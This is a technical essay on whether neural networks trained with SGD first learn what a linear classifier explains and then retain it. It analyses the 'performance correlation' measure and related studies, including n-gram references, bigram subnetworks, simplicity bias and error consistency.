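Let μ(F;G) be the performance correlation between a network F and a reference classifier G. The conjecture is that there are references G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on, each more complex than the last, and training steps T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on, each later than the last, such that

μ(F_t;G_i) ≈ I(F_t;Y) up to step T_i,

μ(F_t;G_i) ≈ I(G_i;Y) after step T_i.

If G₁ is the linear classifier and T₁ is T0, the two lines are the paper's first and second claims. On higher rungs, too, each reference explains nearly all of the network's performance up to its own step, and the network keeps that part of its performance afterwards.

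Nakkiran and colleagues write that the right measure of complexity is unclear and may depend on the data, the architecture and even the starting weights. Without such a measure, the conjecture is too easy to satisfy. If every checkpoint of a network is a noisy copy of every later one, the network's own checkpoints satisfy both lines of the conjecture, even if the early ones are not simple in any sense. Testing the conjecture requires reference models whose simplicity is defined independently of when the network resembles them.

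A footnote adds that the conjecture assumes each rung is itself explained by the rungs below it. This can't mean completely explained, because a higher rung has more information about the label. It means that the lower rungs explain as much of the higher one as they can, so the higher rung already contains what they know. The assumption matters because the experiments compare the network with one reference at a time. In symbols, it is

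μ(F;G₁,…,G_i) ≈ μ(F;G_i),

so that all the rungs up to G_i together explain no more of the network than G_i does alone.

If the conjecture holds exactly, the assumption follows from it. At T₂ the network would carry as much information about the label as G₂ does, and none that G₂ lacks. As with L at T₀, the network would then have to match G₂'s labels exactly or reverse all of them. At T₂ the network has also kept what it shares with G₁, so G₂ must contain that too.

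The assumption could easily fail with real classifiers. Suppose G₁ is right on 75% of photographs and G₂ on 87%. If G₁ is a copy of G₂ with about 16% of the labels flipped at random, it adds nothing to G₂. But if their errors are unrelated, G₁ adds 0.088 bits to G₂, nearly half of the 0.189 bits it provides alone. The two together might then explain much more of a network's performance than G₂ alone.

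This would be easy to check. With two classes, F, three references and Y have only 32 possible combinations of values, and a test set of 10,000 images is large enough to estimate how often each occurs. Nakkiran and colleagues do not report the joint calculation.

### An 18-layer network and three shallower ones

Nakkiran and colleagues tested the conjecture on the task of distinguishing the first five CIFAR-10 classes from the last five, where the best linear classifier reaches only 58% accuracy. Their network, an 18-layer ResNet, reached over 90%. A ResNet is a convolutional network in which blocks of layers add their output to their input. The reference models were convolutional networks with 2, 4 and 6 layers, based on the shallowest layers of the ResNet, so depth served as the measure of complexity.

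They first trained the ResNet to the end, then trained each reference to reproduce the ResNet's final predictions on the training images. All the networks used batches of 128, a step size of 0.01 and momentum, which carries part of each weight change over into the next step. The linear experiments used plain SGD instead.

At first μ was close to I(F;Y) for all three references, and then the curves levelled off one after another. The order in which they levelled off is weak evidence for the ladder, because μ(F;G_i) cannot exceed I(G_i;Y). The deeper references are more accurate, so their curves have higher ceilings. The curves for almost any set of references with increasing accuracy would level off in the same order.

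The shares at the end of each phase are more informative, because they can be compared with the share expected by chance from a null model of the same accuracy. The first two columns of figures below are from the paper. The last two are calculated from them, assuming balanced classes and evenly spread errors.

| Reference | Explained share | Null share | Accuracy that would give this null share | Part of the distance from the null share to 1 |
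| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2-layer network | 0.68 | 0.20 | 73% | 60% |
| 4-layer network | 0.72 | 0.31 | 78% | 59% |
| 6-layer network | 0.72 | 0.40 | 82% | 53% |

All three references explain much more than a classifier with unrelated errors would. The share for the 2-layer network corresponds to agreement with the ResNet on about 78% of test images, compared with 61% by chance. For the 6-layer network, the figures are 82% and 70%. But the explained share barely rises with depth while the share expected by chance doubles, so the deeper references do somewhat worse relative to chance. Each reference also leaves more than a quarter of the ResNet's information unexplained at the end of its phase, which is some way from the approximate equality in the conjecture.

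### Why the phases blur

Nakkiran and colleagues note that the phases separate less clearly for the 4-layer and 6-layer networks than for the 2-layer network and the linear classifier. One of the two reasons they suggest is that depth may be an imperfect measure of simplicity. The ResNet might learn some things early that are hard for a 4-layer network, and other things late that are easy for one.

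The other problem is that training a reference on the final network's outputs may not find the simple classifier that best explains the network earlier in training. They point out that even a reference with the same architecture as the ResNet would not recover it exactly. Unlike a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss, a 6-layer network can reach many different solutions with similar accuracy, and only some will resemble what the ResNet had learned at that point.

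Fitting to the final network also biases the test toward finding retention. Suppose the ResNet learned to recognize certain frogs early and later lost this ability. A reference fitted to its final predictions would probably not capture the lost ability, so μ could not reveal the loss. The reference would also tend to share the final network's errors, which raises μ late in training, the period that the second half of the conjecture concerns. For the linear version of this task, Nakkiran and colleagues fitted L at T0 instead. Fitting each G_i to the network at T_i would give a fairer test of retention here too.

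The size of this advantage depends on the ResNet's final accuracy on the training images, which they do not report. They followed training into the overfitting phase. If the ResNet classified every training image correctly by then, its predictions on those images were the true labels. The references would be ordinary networks trained on the task, with no information about the particular solution the ResNet had found. That would remove the advantage and help to explain the blurred phases.

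The paper's evidence for retention is that the curves stay flat during overfitting. The paper says this about I(G_i;Y), but that quantity is constant for any fixed classifier, so it presumably means μ(F_t;G_i). As with the linear classifier, high accuracy alone raises μ towards its maximum, and the published null shares cover only the end of each phase.

A second ResNet with different starting weights, stopped at the same accuracy as each reference, would be a useful control. Its share would show how well one training run explains another with the same architecture. If that share were 0.75, the 6-layer network's 0.72 would be close to the best we could expect, whereas a share of 0.95 would mean that the 6-layer network explains much less than a reference could.

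### Word counts as references for language models

For language models, n-gram models provide a series of increasingly complex references that does not depend on any choice of architecture. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the preceding text. An n-gram model uses only the last n − 1 tokens and bases its predictions on counts in the training text. The simplest is the unigram model, which ignores the context and gives each token a probability equal to its overall frequency. A bigram model uses only the last token, so after "New" it gives "York" a high probability. Researchers can choose n, which measures the reference model's complexity, before they look at the network.

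*Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models* (2021) used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, to compare models with the first two rungs during training. It found that the models first approached the unigram distribution, then moved away from it while still approaching the bigram distribution, and later moved away from that as well.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, extended the comparison to 1,418 checkpoints of models from three families of architecture, with between 14 million and 12 billion weights. For about 78,000 words in natural sentences, they correlated the log probability each checkpoint gave the word with the log probability from n-gram models, for n from 1 to 5. The correlation peaked first for n = 1, then for n = 2,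 and so on. After each peak, the correlation with the simpler n-gram models fell, and it fell further in larger language models.

They also predicted each checkpoint's log-probabilities from the word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the context. Together, these explained 86% to 98% of the variance at the best point in training, depending on the model, and at least half at every checkpoint after the earliest steps.

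These percentages are not explained shares in the sense of μ, because the correlation measures how similar the two models' probabilities are, whether or not the similarity helps either model predict the word. The correct answer does enter the calculation, since Michaelov and colleagues look up the probability of the word that actually occurred. But two models that make the same bad predictions still correlate perfectly. In this respect the correlation is closer to I(F;L) than to μ.

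The falling correlations are therefore compatible with retention. In the photograph example, μ stays at 0.189 bits as the network goes from copying L to perfect accuracy, while I(F;L) falls from 1 bit to 0.189 bits. Likewise, a language model that keeps all of a bigram model's predictive information and adds to it will resemble the bigram model less and less. Michaelov and colleagues also find that models continue to give frequent words too much probability relative to the words' 5-gram probabilities, so the lowest rung still has some influence.

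Computing μ itself for next-token prediction is difficult because there are so many classes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the network's top prediction, the bigram model's top prediction and the true token can combine in 125 trillion ways. A researcher could avoid this by asking a two-class question, such as whether the next token is one of the most common words, and converting both models' predictions to yes or no. The table of counts would then have eight groups again.

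### Finding a bigram model inside a network

A network might still contain a simple predictor even after its own predictions no longer match that predictor's. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for one in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion weights. They froze a model's weights and trained a mask, which has one number per weight that determines whether that weight is kept or set to zero. Training rewarded masks that made the remaining network predict like a bigram model and penalized keeping many weights. The mask did not cover the weights that convert tokens into vectors and back.

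They computed each masked network's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token. In every model they found a subnetwork whose surprisals correlated above 0.95 with those of a bigram model. About 10 million weights were enough for nearly the best result, whatever the size of the full model. In Pythia 1B, a subnetwork with 0.17% of the maskable weights reached a correlation of 0.959, compared with 0.632 for the full model.

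Chang and Bergen repeated the search at checkpoints during training. In Pythia 1B, the subnetworks matched the bigram model best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model did. With 500,000 weights, the estimated correlation was 0.949 at that point and still 0.919 at step 143,000. They suggest that later training partly reuses these weights for subtler predictions, which makes the bigram information harder to extract.

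A mask can create a function as well as find one, which is a serious problem for this method. Chang and Bergen also found subnetworks with high bigram correlations in networks with random weights, particularly when they inserted the trained weights that convert tokens into vectors and back. The correlations were lower than in trained models, but a successful search alone still doesn't show that training put a bigram model in the network.

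Removing the subnetwork gives better evidence. Setting its weights to zero and keeping the rest made the model's predictions much worse, and its text degenerated into repetitions of a single common token. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. The full model clearly depends on the subnetwork's weights, though it may use them for more than bigram prediction.

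μ and the mask correlation can disagree because they concern different things. μ depends only on the labels that the complete network predicts. The mask correlation describes what part of the network can do alone, and the target during the search is the bigram model's probabilities, not the true next token. A model could contain an excellent bigram subnetwork and fail to use it, in which case μ could be low. Equally, μ could be high in a network from which no small subnetwork reproduces the reference.

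### Splitting information by length of context

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) uses the same chain rule that μ comes from to measure how much of a language model's internal information concerns nearby words. It studies checkpoints of the OLMo2 models with 1, 7 and 32 billion weights, on 10,000 samples of web text.

At each layer, a language model represents every token by a vector, a long list of numbers. Conklin and colleagues compare each vector's direction with 100 random directions and divide it among them, with more going to the closer ones. The average over all tokens is a distribution over the 100 directions, and its entropy is H(Z). They then repeat the calculation using only the vectors for one particular token, such as "bank". The average reduction in entropy is the information that the vectors carry about the current token. If A is the current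 token and B the one before it, the chain rule gives

I(Z;A,B) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;B|A).

The last term is the information about the previous token that the current token does not supply. They continue in this way up to four tokens, average over the layers and divide each term by H(Z). The residual probably reflects longer contexts.

Most of the information in the models concerned the current token and the three before it. In the smallest model, more of the information concerned the current token and less concerned its context than in the larger models. Across 47 published models, those with a smaller proportion of current-token information and a larger proportion of context information tended to score better on benchmarks.

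These proportions differ from an explained share in three ways. They describe internal vectors instead of predictions. They condition on the actual words in the input, whereas μ conditions on a reference model's prediction. They also leave out the correct next token, so a model could score highly for information about the previous word without using that information to predict anything. The nearest equivalent for a classifier would be I(F;L) divided by H(F).

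The estimates for longer contexts are also less certain. Most four-token sequences are rare, so each has only a few vectors, which will look more concentrated than a large sample would. This probably inflates the information attributed to longer contexts, much as small counts inflate I(F;Y|L). Conklin and colleagues consider their estimates reliable for up to three tokens and include the fourth mainly for reference. The "forgetting" in their title is the loss of detail about the input as the vectors become more compressed, so it does not contradict the claim that networks retain what helps them predict.

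### Simple functions or simple statistics?

Related studies examine which statistics of the data a network uses, rather than which functions it computes. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained a ResNet on artificial images that matched each CIFAR-10 class only in its average pixel values and the correlations between pairs of pixels. For about 50 steps, it did as well on real test images as the same network trained on real images. With more realistic artificial images, the match lasted for 1,000 to 2,000 steps. They stress that this doesn't directly imply that networks learn increasingly complex functions. A single artificial neuron shows the same progression, although its boundary stays straight. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, instead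 trained on real images and tested on artificial ones, where accuracy rose early and later fell. Unlike μ, which measures retention on real images, this shows a loss of ability on artificial ones. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, an argument for studying how models develop during training, call this work a promising foundation for a scientific theory. But they suggest that networks may simply favour patterns that are unusually frequent in the training data, and that these happen to be simple because of nature or the way people collect data. The n-gram results cannot distinguish a preference for simple patterns from a preference for frequent ones, because a pair of words never occurs more often than either word in it.

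## Checking whether the result survives a change of setup

Nakkiran and colleagues make their claims about "natural settings", a term that covers far more than the few setups in which they measured μ. They write that their results were consistent across architectures and hyperparameters (settings the researcher chooses, such as the step size), and that regularization made little difference in preliminary experiments. They give no numbers for either statement.

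| What could change | Where they report μ | What they only assert | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting weights | Ten random draws from one standard recipe | Badly chosen starts break the pattern | μ for other scales or bad starts |
| Step size | 0.001 and 0.01 | Consistent results | Much larger steps |
| Optimizer | Plain SGD, and SGD with momentum for the ResNet | Nothing | Adam and other adaptive optimizers |
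| Regularization | None | Little effect | Size of any effect |
| Architecture | Small convolutional and fully connected networks, one ResNet | Consistent results | Transformers |
| Label noise | None added | Nothing | Wrong training labels |
| Class balance | Balanced classes | Nothing | Unbalanced classes |
| Dataset | MNIST, CIFAR-10, sinusoid | Similar results with more than two classes | Larger images, text and other data |

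The ResNet experiment used convolutional networks as references, so the published evidence for a *linear* first phase comes entirely from plain SGD.

### Starting weights

The ten runs per task show that the result doesn't depend on one lucky draw of the weights. But all the draws came from the same distribution, so they can't show what happens with much larger weights or with weights that already encode something complicated.

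Nakkiran and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with points in a plane, labelled by a linear classifier with 10% of the labels wrong. They prepared two sets of starting weights, each with 88% training accuracy. They got the first by training a randomly initialized network for 100 ordinary SGD steps, and the second by fitting a network to the same training set plus extra points with random labels. They then continued training on the original data alone. Starting from the second set of weights, the network went on to overfit the training set, but its accuracy on new data did not improve.

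The evidence for this is a set of pictures of decision boundaries, without μ curves. Such curves would not have tested the first claim, because the wrong labels in this problem are unrelated to the points' positions. Once L's prediction is known, nothing else about a point helps to predict its label, so I(F;Y|L) is zero for every network and the explained share is 1 from either start. Only the level of μ could differ, rising to 0.531 bits (the information in a classifier with 90% accuracy) from the good start and staying lower from the bad one. Testing the first claim requires a task with something to learn beyond L, such as distinguishing animals from objects.

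Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, tried bad starts on real images. They made several copies of each training image, blanked out some of the pixels, gave every copy a random label and trained a network to fit them. They then trained it on the correct labels. These are their results for an 18-layer ResNet on all ten CIFAR-10 classes:

| Training on the correct labels | Test accuracy from a random start | Test accuracy from the bad start |
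| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With a penalty on large weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With randomly cropped and flipped images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Training accuracy was essentially 100% in every case. From the bad start, plain SGD changed the weights by only about 0.2 times the length of the final weight vector, compared with 0.95 times from a random start.

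This result shows that SGD's preference for simple solutions depends on where training starts. It doesn't refute a claim about natural settings, because networks aren't normally pretrained on random labels. It also doesn't show the order in which the network learned. At 56% accuracy on ten classes, the network had learned a good deal, but it may have learned the linear part first and then little else, or a mixture from the beginning. A μ curve could help distinguish these two possibilities.

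A NeurIPS reviewer asked Nakkiran and colleagues for such curves in settings where the pattern ought to fail, suggesting a bad initialization, a non-standard parameterization and a different optimizer. Adding a small *negative* penalty on large weights could imitate the different optimizer, since it makes the weights grow and would cancel any hidden tendency of SGD to keep them small. The paper's published graphs cover none of these settings, and apparently nobody has supplied the curves since.

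### Step size, optimizer and regularization

The scale of random starting weights can affect a network's test accuracy. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a 9-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with starting weights at scales from 0.1 to 2.5. With plain SGD, batches of 128 and an initial step size of 0.001, the network fitted more than 99.5% of the training images at every scale, but its test accuracy fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 barely changed the gap.

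The gap shrank with larger steps, with a penalty on large weights, and with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size separately for each weight:

| Training method | Gap with batches of 16 | Gap with batches of 128 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SGD, step size 0.001 | 22.8 points | 26.5 points |
| SGD, step size 0.01 | 9.7 points | 23.8 points |
| SGD, step size 0.1 | 4.5 points | 8.1 points |
| SGD, step size 0.01, with penalty | 0.3 points | 0.3 points |
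| Adam, step size 0.001 | 1.6 points | 4.3 points |

Two other adaptive optimizers, AdamW and Muon, left gaps of 4.7 and 4.0 points with batches of 128. A well-tuned SGD recipe left no measurable gap and reached 94.2% accuracy. It used a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, a weight penalty and data augmentation.

The 2019 image experiments with a linear L used the same small step size of 0.001. Das and colleagues argue that under plain SGD, the influence of the starting scale fades with the sum of the squared step sizes divided by the batch size. This quantity is about 0.003 for the 2019 run on animals against objects, and roughly 0.02 and 0.0003 for the first row of the table, so the 2019 run falls between two settings with gaps of more than 20 points. The comparison is rough because the networks differ, but it suggests that the 2019 results could depend on the standard starting scale.

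A modern training recipe would not necessarily remove this dependence from the first phase. Das and colleagues measured the accuracy of the network selected after a full run, by which time a good recipe has removed the influence of the starting scale. The linear phase comes early, when the recipe has had less time to do this. The starting scale could therefore well affect what a network learns first even if it doesn't affect final accuracy.

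### Wrong labels and unbalanced classes

The four main tasks have no deliberately wrong labels, so fitting the whole training set did little harm to test accuracy. This makes them an easy test of the second claim. A harder test would be to flip, say, 20% of the training labels and train until the network fits the flipped labels too. If the network then performed worse on new data, μ would show whether it had lost some of what L explains.

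The test labels should stay correct, because noise in them lowers every information value. Suppose we flipped 10% of the test labels in the earlier example of animals versus objects. A classifier with 75% accuracy would now score 70%, and its information would fall from 0.189 to 0.119 bits even though its predictions had not changed. The explained share would rise only from 0.80 to 0.81.

Restoring the two animal classes that Nakkiran and colleagues left out, deer and frogs, would be a mild test of class balance, since animals would then make up 60% of the photographs. With a much stronger imbalance, the measurement can fail. A linear classifier L trained on the logistic loss may predict the larger class for every example, in which case its predictions carry no information about the label and can't explain any of the network's performance. Training L on equal numbers from each class, or moving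 its threshold, would usually fix this.

### A task with no linear signal

In a parity task, the label is the product of a hidden subset of +1 and −1 inputs. If the subset has at least two members, the task has no linear signal. Theodosis proves this by showing that each input matches the label exactly half the time, because flipping some other member of the subset flips the label. Since no input correlates with the label, no weighted sum of the inputs does either.

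A linear classifier can still do somewhat better than chance on parity. Parity on two inputs is the four-corner example of Marx and colleagues, in which a linear classifier gets three corners right. With ten hidden inputs, the best linear classifier is right about 62% of the time, but training on the logistic loss will not find it. When all the weights are zero, no small change to them reduces the average loss, and because the loss is convex, zero is the best solution. The trained L is therefore at chance, apart from sampling noise. Since μ cannot exceed I(L;Y), it stays at or near zero however much the network learns, and there is no linear phase to measure.

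The network may not learn anything either. The average gradient determines SGD's steps, and the hidden subset affects it only through the correlation between the label and certain functions computed from the network. With d inputs there are 2^d possible parities, all uncorrelated with one another, so a given function can correlate appreciably with only a few of them. For a typical subset, the squared correlation is about 1/2^d of the function's average squared size, which for 50 inputs is less than one part in 10^15. The examples do contain enough information to identify the subset, since ordinary algebra can recover it from about 2d of them.

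Parities on two of the 50 inputs are more useful for testing μ. There are only 1,225 of them, so this argument doesn't rule out a network learning one. A network that did should have an explained share near zero throughout, and a high share would point to a mistake in the measurement.

### Tasks where the linear rule is enough

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built the opposite kind of task, with a linear feature and more complex features that predict the label equally well. In one dataset, each example has 50 coordinates. The first is positive for one class and negative for the other. Along each of the remaining 49, the two classes alternate in five separate bands, so a classifier needs four thresholds to use it. (They also rotated the data at random, so that no feature lined up with a single input.)

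To find out which features a trained network used, researchers replaced a coordinate's values with values drawn from other examples. Replacing the linear coordinate's values reduced the network's accuracy to chance. Replacing the values of all the banded coordinates made no difference, even when there were 249 of them. Yet networks trained without the linear coordinate learned the bands perfectly. The result held across architectures, optimizers, weight penalties and dropout.

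The result was the same for images made by placing a handwritten 0 above an automobile or a 1 above a truck. Four large convolutional networks, including a 50-layer ResNet, relied only on the digit, although one of them distinguished the vehicles with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the vehicles alone.

In another dataset, the linear coordinate was uninformative for 10% of the examples, which limited a linear classifier to 95% accuracy. Each of the other coordinates had seven bands and predicted the label perfectly. Fully connected networks still relied only on the linear coordinate and scored 94% to 95% on new data. They fitted at least 98% of the training examples, so they had apparently memorized most of the ambiguous ones instead of learning the bands.

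Shah and colleagues did not compute μ, but its final values can be calculated from these accuracies. The table compares the networks they observed with hypothetical networks that used the bands.

| Dataset | Features the network uses | I(F;Y), in bits | μ, in bits | Explained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect linear coordinate | Linear (observed) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Perfect linear coordinate | Bands | 1 | 1 | 1 |
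| Noisy linear coordinate | Linear (observed) | 0.71 | 0.64 to 0.71 | 0.90 to 1 |
| Noisy linear coordinate | Bands | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

The range in the third row depends on whether the network and L make the same guesses on the ambiguous examples. μ is useless on the first dataset, because L leaves no uncertainty about the label and so "explains" any network completely. The researcher would instead have to shuffle the linear coordinate in the test set and check whether the network still did better than chance.

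On the noisy dataset, μ is informative. Both curves would rise to about 0.7 bits, as in the first phase of the 2019 graphs, and then stop without entering the middle phase. Learning the linear part first and keeping it therefore doesn't guarantee good generalization, because the network can stop there and miss a better rule.

The preference for simple features may be weaker on other datasets than on these. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, point out that evidence for this preference comes from partly artificial data because there is no general definition of a feature. On CIFAR-10, though, the networks in the 2019 study performed much better than the linear classifier.

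The amount of training data may affect how much of a network's performance a linear classifier explains. In *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) treat a network as minimizing the total bits needed to describe its rule and correct the rule's predictions. Only the correction bits grow with the number of examples, so a complex rule that takes 4,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.2 bits of correction per example gives a smaller total beyond 20,000 examples. They report that networks switched features as predicted on coloured MNIST digits, where the task was to tell small digits from large ones. This is close to one of the 2019 tasks, so a natural extension would be to repeat that measurement with different amounts of training data.

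### Evidence from newer models

No published study appears to have recomputed μ on a new setup, such as one with transformers (the architecture behind most current language models) or adaptive optimizers, in the seven years since the 2019 results. Other measures provide related evidence, but it cannot replace a replication.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, studied CLIP models, which OpenAI trained to match images with text. They gradually blended one image's coarse patterns into another image and recorded how much the model's output varied, then did the same with fine detail. Their measure of simplicity is the ratio of the two sensitivities. After further training on classification, this ratio was 3.18 for a vision transformer, 1.59 for a 50-layer ResNet and 0.57 for a 101-layer ResNet.

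The transformer therefore had the strongest preference for coarse patterns, which is weak evidence that the 2019 result carries over. But the two ResNets differ by a factor of nearly three, so architecture type can't be the only influence. The ratio also describes finished models rather than the order in which they learned, and a function of coarse patterns need not be linear. Chang and colleagues' review of existing simplicity measures covers several methods but not performance correlation, which fits the impression that few people use it.

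For language, *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) reports that transformers trained to fill in missing words learn interactions among a few words before more complex ones. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) uses the measure closest to μ, tracking conditional mutual information while transformers learn to add four numbers. As with parity, a low-order digit of one number reveals almost nothing about the answer's digit when the other numbers are unknown, but it becomes informative given the carry to the next column. The models learned the strongest direct signals first and the lower digits later. The paper conditions on the carry, a property of the sum, whereas μ conditions on a simpler classifier's prediction, so the result doesn't show how much of a transformer's early success a linear classifier would explain.

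### Reruns that would make a new result convincing

Each rerun should change only one thing, use several choices of L, and report null shares and error bars. Comparisons between setups should use checkpoints with equal accuracy, because the null share rises with accuracy and different optimizers reach a given accuracy at different steps.

1. Reproduce the original result for animals against objects, where the share at T0 was 0.80 and the null share 0.31.
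2. Vary the scale of the starting weights, then add a start pretrained on random labels. The first claim would be much stronger if the share stayed high at every ordinary scale.
3. Replace plain SGD with Adam, and separately with a well-tuned SGD recipe.
4. Train a small transformer on the same photographs, with the same L.
5. Flip 20% of the training labels, keep the test labels correct, and train until the network fits them all.
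6. Run two controls with known answers. A network that learns a two-input parity should have a share near zero, and on Shah and colleagues' noisy dataset both curves should stop at about 0.7 bits.

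## Comparing the measure with measures of agreement

Few researchers have used performance correlation, but many have measured how similar two classifiers are by comparing their predictions on each example. Their results are relevant to both 2019 claims, but their measures do not always rank classifiers in the same order as μ, so it helps to know how to convert between them.

### Raw agreement and error consistency

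Raw agreement, A, is the fraction of test examples on which two classifiers predict the same label. With two classes, they agree exactly when both are right or both are wrong. With more classes, they can both be wrong and still predict different labels.

Agreement rises with accuracy even if the classifiers have nothing else in common. If their accuracies are a_F and a_L and their errors are unrelated, the fraction of examples on which both are right or both are wrong is

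C = a_F a_L + (1 − a_F)(1 − a_L).

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a measure they call error consistency. It is Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960 for comparing human raters, applied to whether each answer is right or wrong:

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

For more than two classes, A has to be the fraction of examples that both classifiers get right or both get wrong. κ is 0 if their errors are unrelated, 1 if they err on the same examples, and negative if they share fewer errors than expected by chance. In the worked example for animals against objects at T0, the network and L agree on 6,800 of 8,000 photographs, so A is 85%. C is 62.5%, so κ is 0.60.

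Geirhos and his co-authors compared people with sixteen convolutional networks on tasks such as recognizing line drawings, silhouettes and objects covered in another object's texture. The most consistent pair of networks had a κ of 0.793, although one had 121 layers and the other 18. On the images with misleading textures, κ averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between a person and a 50-layer ResNet. Because very different architectures can make much the same mistakes, Geirhos and colleagues treat consistent errors as necessary but not sufficient for two systems to share a strategy. The same limit applies to μ, since a network could produce L's labels through a non-linear computation.

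Estimates of κ can be noisy, partly because some experiments are small. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) uses bootstrap intervals to show that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that κ is too unstable to separate one model from another. With 160 images, the number of line drawings in the 2020 study, a κ of 0.60 has a standard error of about 0.07. With 8,000 photographs the standard error is about 0.01, so sampling noise is a minor concern for the tasks of Nakkiran and colleagues.

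### What the reported shares imply

The 2019 paper gives no figures for agreement or κ at T0, but both follow from the explained shares under three assumptions: balanced classes, evenly spread errors, and a network exactly as accurate as L. Let a be the common accuracy. When the two classifiers agree, they are right with probability

r = 1/2 + (2a − 1)/(2A).

When they disagree, each is equally likely to be right, so their predictions give no information about the label. Together they carry A[1 − h(r)] bits, and therefore

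μ = 2[1 − h(a)] − A[1 − h(r)].

With 75% accuracy and 85% agreement, r is 0.794 and μ is 0.151 bits, as in the full table of counts.

At a fixed accuracy, μ always rises with agreement. Any extra agreement must be split equally between cases where both are right and cases where both are wrong, or the accuracies would change. Agreement therefore becomes more common but a less reliable sign of the true label. The loss of reliability matters more, because 1 − h(r) is a convex function of (2a − 1)/A that starts from zero, so its product with A falls as A grows. The joint information therefore falls and μ rises. For networks that are all exactly as accurate as L, μ, A and κ give the same ranking.

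It does make a difference when comparing tasks, because their accuracies differ. The last three columns below are calculated from the published shares and approximate accuracies.

| Task | Accuracy | Explained share at T0 | Agreement | Agreement expected by chance | κ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, 0–4 against 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 87% | 77% | 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, animals against objects | 75% | 0.80 | 85% | 63% | 0.60 |
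| CIFAR-10, first five against last five | 58% | 0.74 | 80% | 51% | 0.58 |
| Sinusoid | 80% | 0.74 | 83% | 68% | 0.46 |

MNIST ranks first by raw agreement, a close second by explained share, and last by κ. Correcting the explained shares with the null model also puts MNIST last and the sinusoid next to last. Correcting for chance therefore changes the ranking much more than switching from bits to agreement does.

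The small difference between the two CIFAR-10 tasks means little. If the accuracy for animals against objects were 78.5%, which would fit the task's reported null share better, κ would be 0.57 instead of 0.60, and MNIST would still rank last.

These figures also make the shares easier to interpret. At the end of the first phase, the network and L give different labels on roughly 13% to 20% of test examples. That is far fewer than if their errors were unrelated, but too many to call the network a copy of L.

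### When the accuracies differ

The network and L are equally accurate only around T0. Before and after that step, μ and the agreement measures can support opposite conclusions. The table uses the earlier L, which classifies 300 of 400 photographs correctly, and adds a new network, which makes all 100 of L's mistakes and another 40 of its own, spread evenly over the two classes. The new network is therefore as accurate as the noisy copy.

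| Network | Accuracy | Agreement with L | κ | Explained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noisy copy of L | 65% | 80% | 0.53 | 1 |
| L's mistakes plus 40 more | 65% | 90% | 0.76 | 0.33 |
| Reversed copy of L | 25% | 0% | −0.60 | 1 |
| Perfect | 100% | 75% | 0 | 0.19 |

By agreement and κ, the new network is much closer to L than the noisy copy is. Yet L explains only a third of the new network's performance, because the network disagrees with L only on photographs that L gets right. The network's label can therefore be used to check L's: L is certainly right when the two differ, and right 72% of the time when they match. This check provides 0.044 of the 0.066 bits of information that the network's label gives about the correct label. The noisy copy disagrees with L at random, so its label gives no information about whether L is right.

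This makes the explained share a strange measure of resemblance. A low share before T0 could mean that the network has learned something L hasn't, or that it has learned only some of what L has learned and fails selectively on the rest. A researcher who finds a low share early in training should check the agreement before concluding that the network is doing something non-linear. The published curves don't raise this problem, because μ stays close to I(F;Y) early on.

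At the end of training, κ necessarily becomes zero, whatever the network has learned, because a perfect network makes no errors that could be related to L's.

### Accuracy on the examples a simple model gets right

The second claim, that the network keeps what the linear classifier got right, suggests a more direct measurement. Mangalam and Prabhu (2019), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Learn Shallow Learnable Examples First?*, first trained a simple model to completion. They then trained a deep network and, after every step, counted the test examples that both models got right, that both got wrong, and that only one of them got right. From these counts they computed the network's accuracy on two parts of the test set:

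R₊ = (both right) / (simple model right),

R₋ = (only the network right) / (simple model wrong).

They also tracked the ratio R₊/R₋, which is 1 when the two models' errors are unrelated, whatever the models' accuracies. In the worked example at T0, the network is right on 5,400 of the 6,000 photographs that L gets right (R₊ = 90%) and on 600 of the 2,000 that L gets wrong (R₋ = 30%), so the ratio is 3.

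They used a small convolutional network on MNIST, a 121-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and a 101-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100. In every combination of dataset and models, the ratio began at 1 and rose quickly to a sharp peak, sometimes in less than a fifth of the first epoch. It then declined slowly and settled above 1, so even after hundreds of epochs the network did better on the examples that the simple model got right.

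R₊ cannot exceed 1, so the ratio has to fall after its peak as the network becomes more accurate on the remaining examples. The decline is therefore not a sign of forgetting. The early peak supports the idea that networks first learn what simple models can learn.

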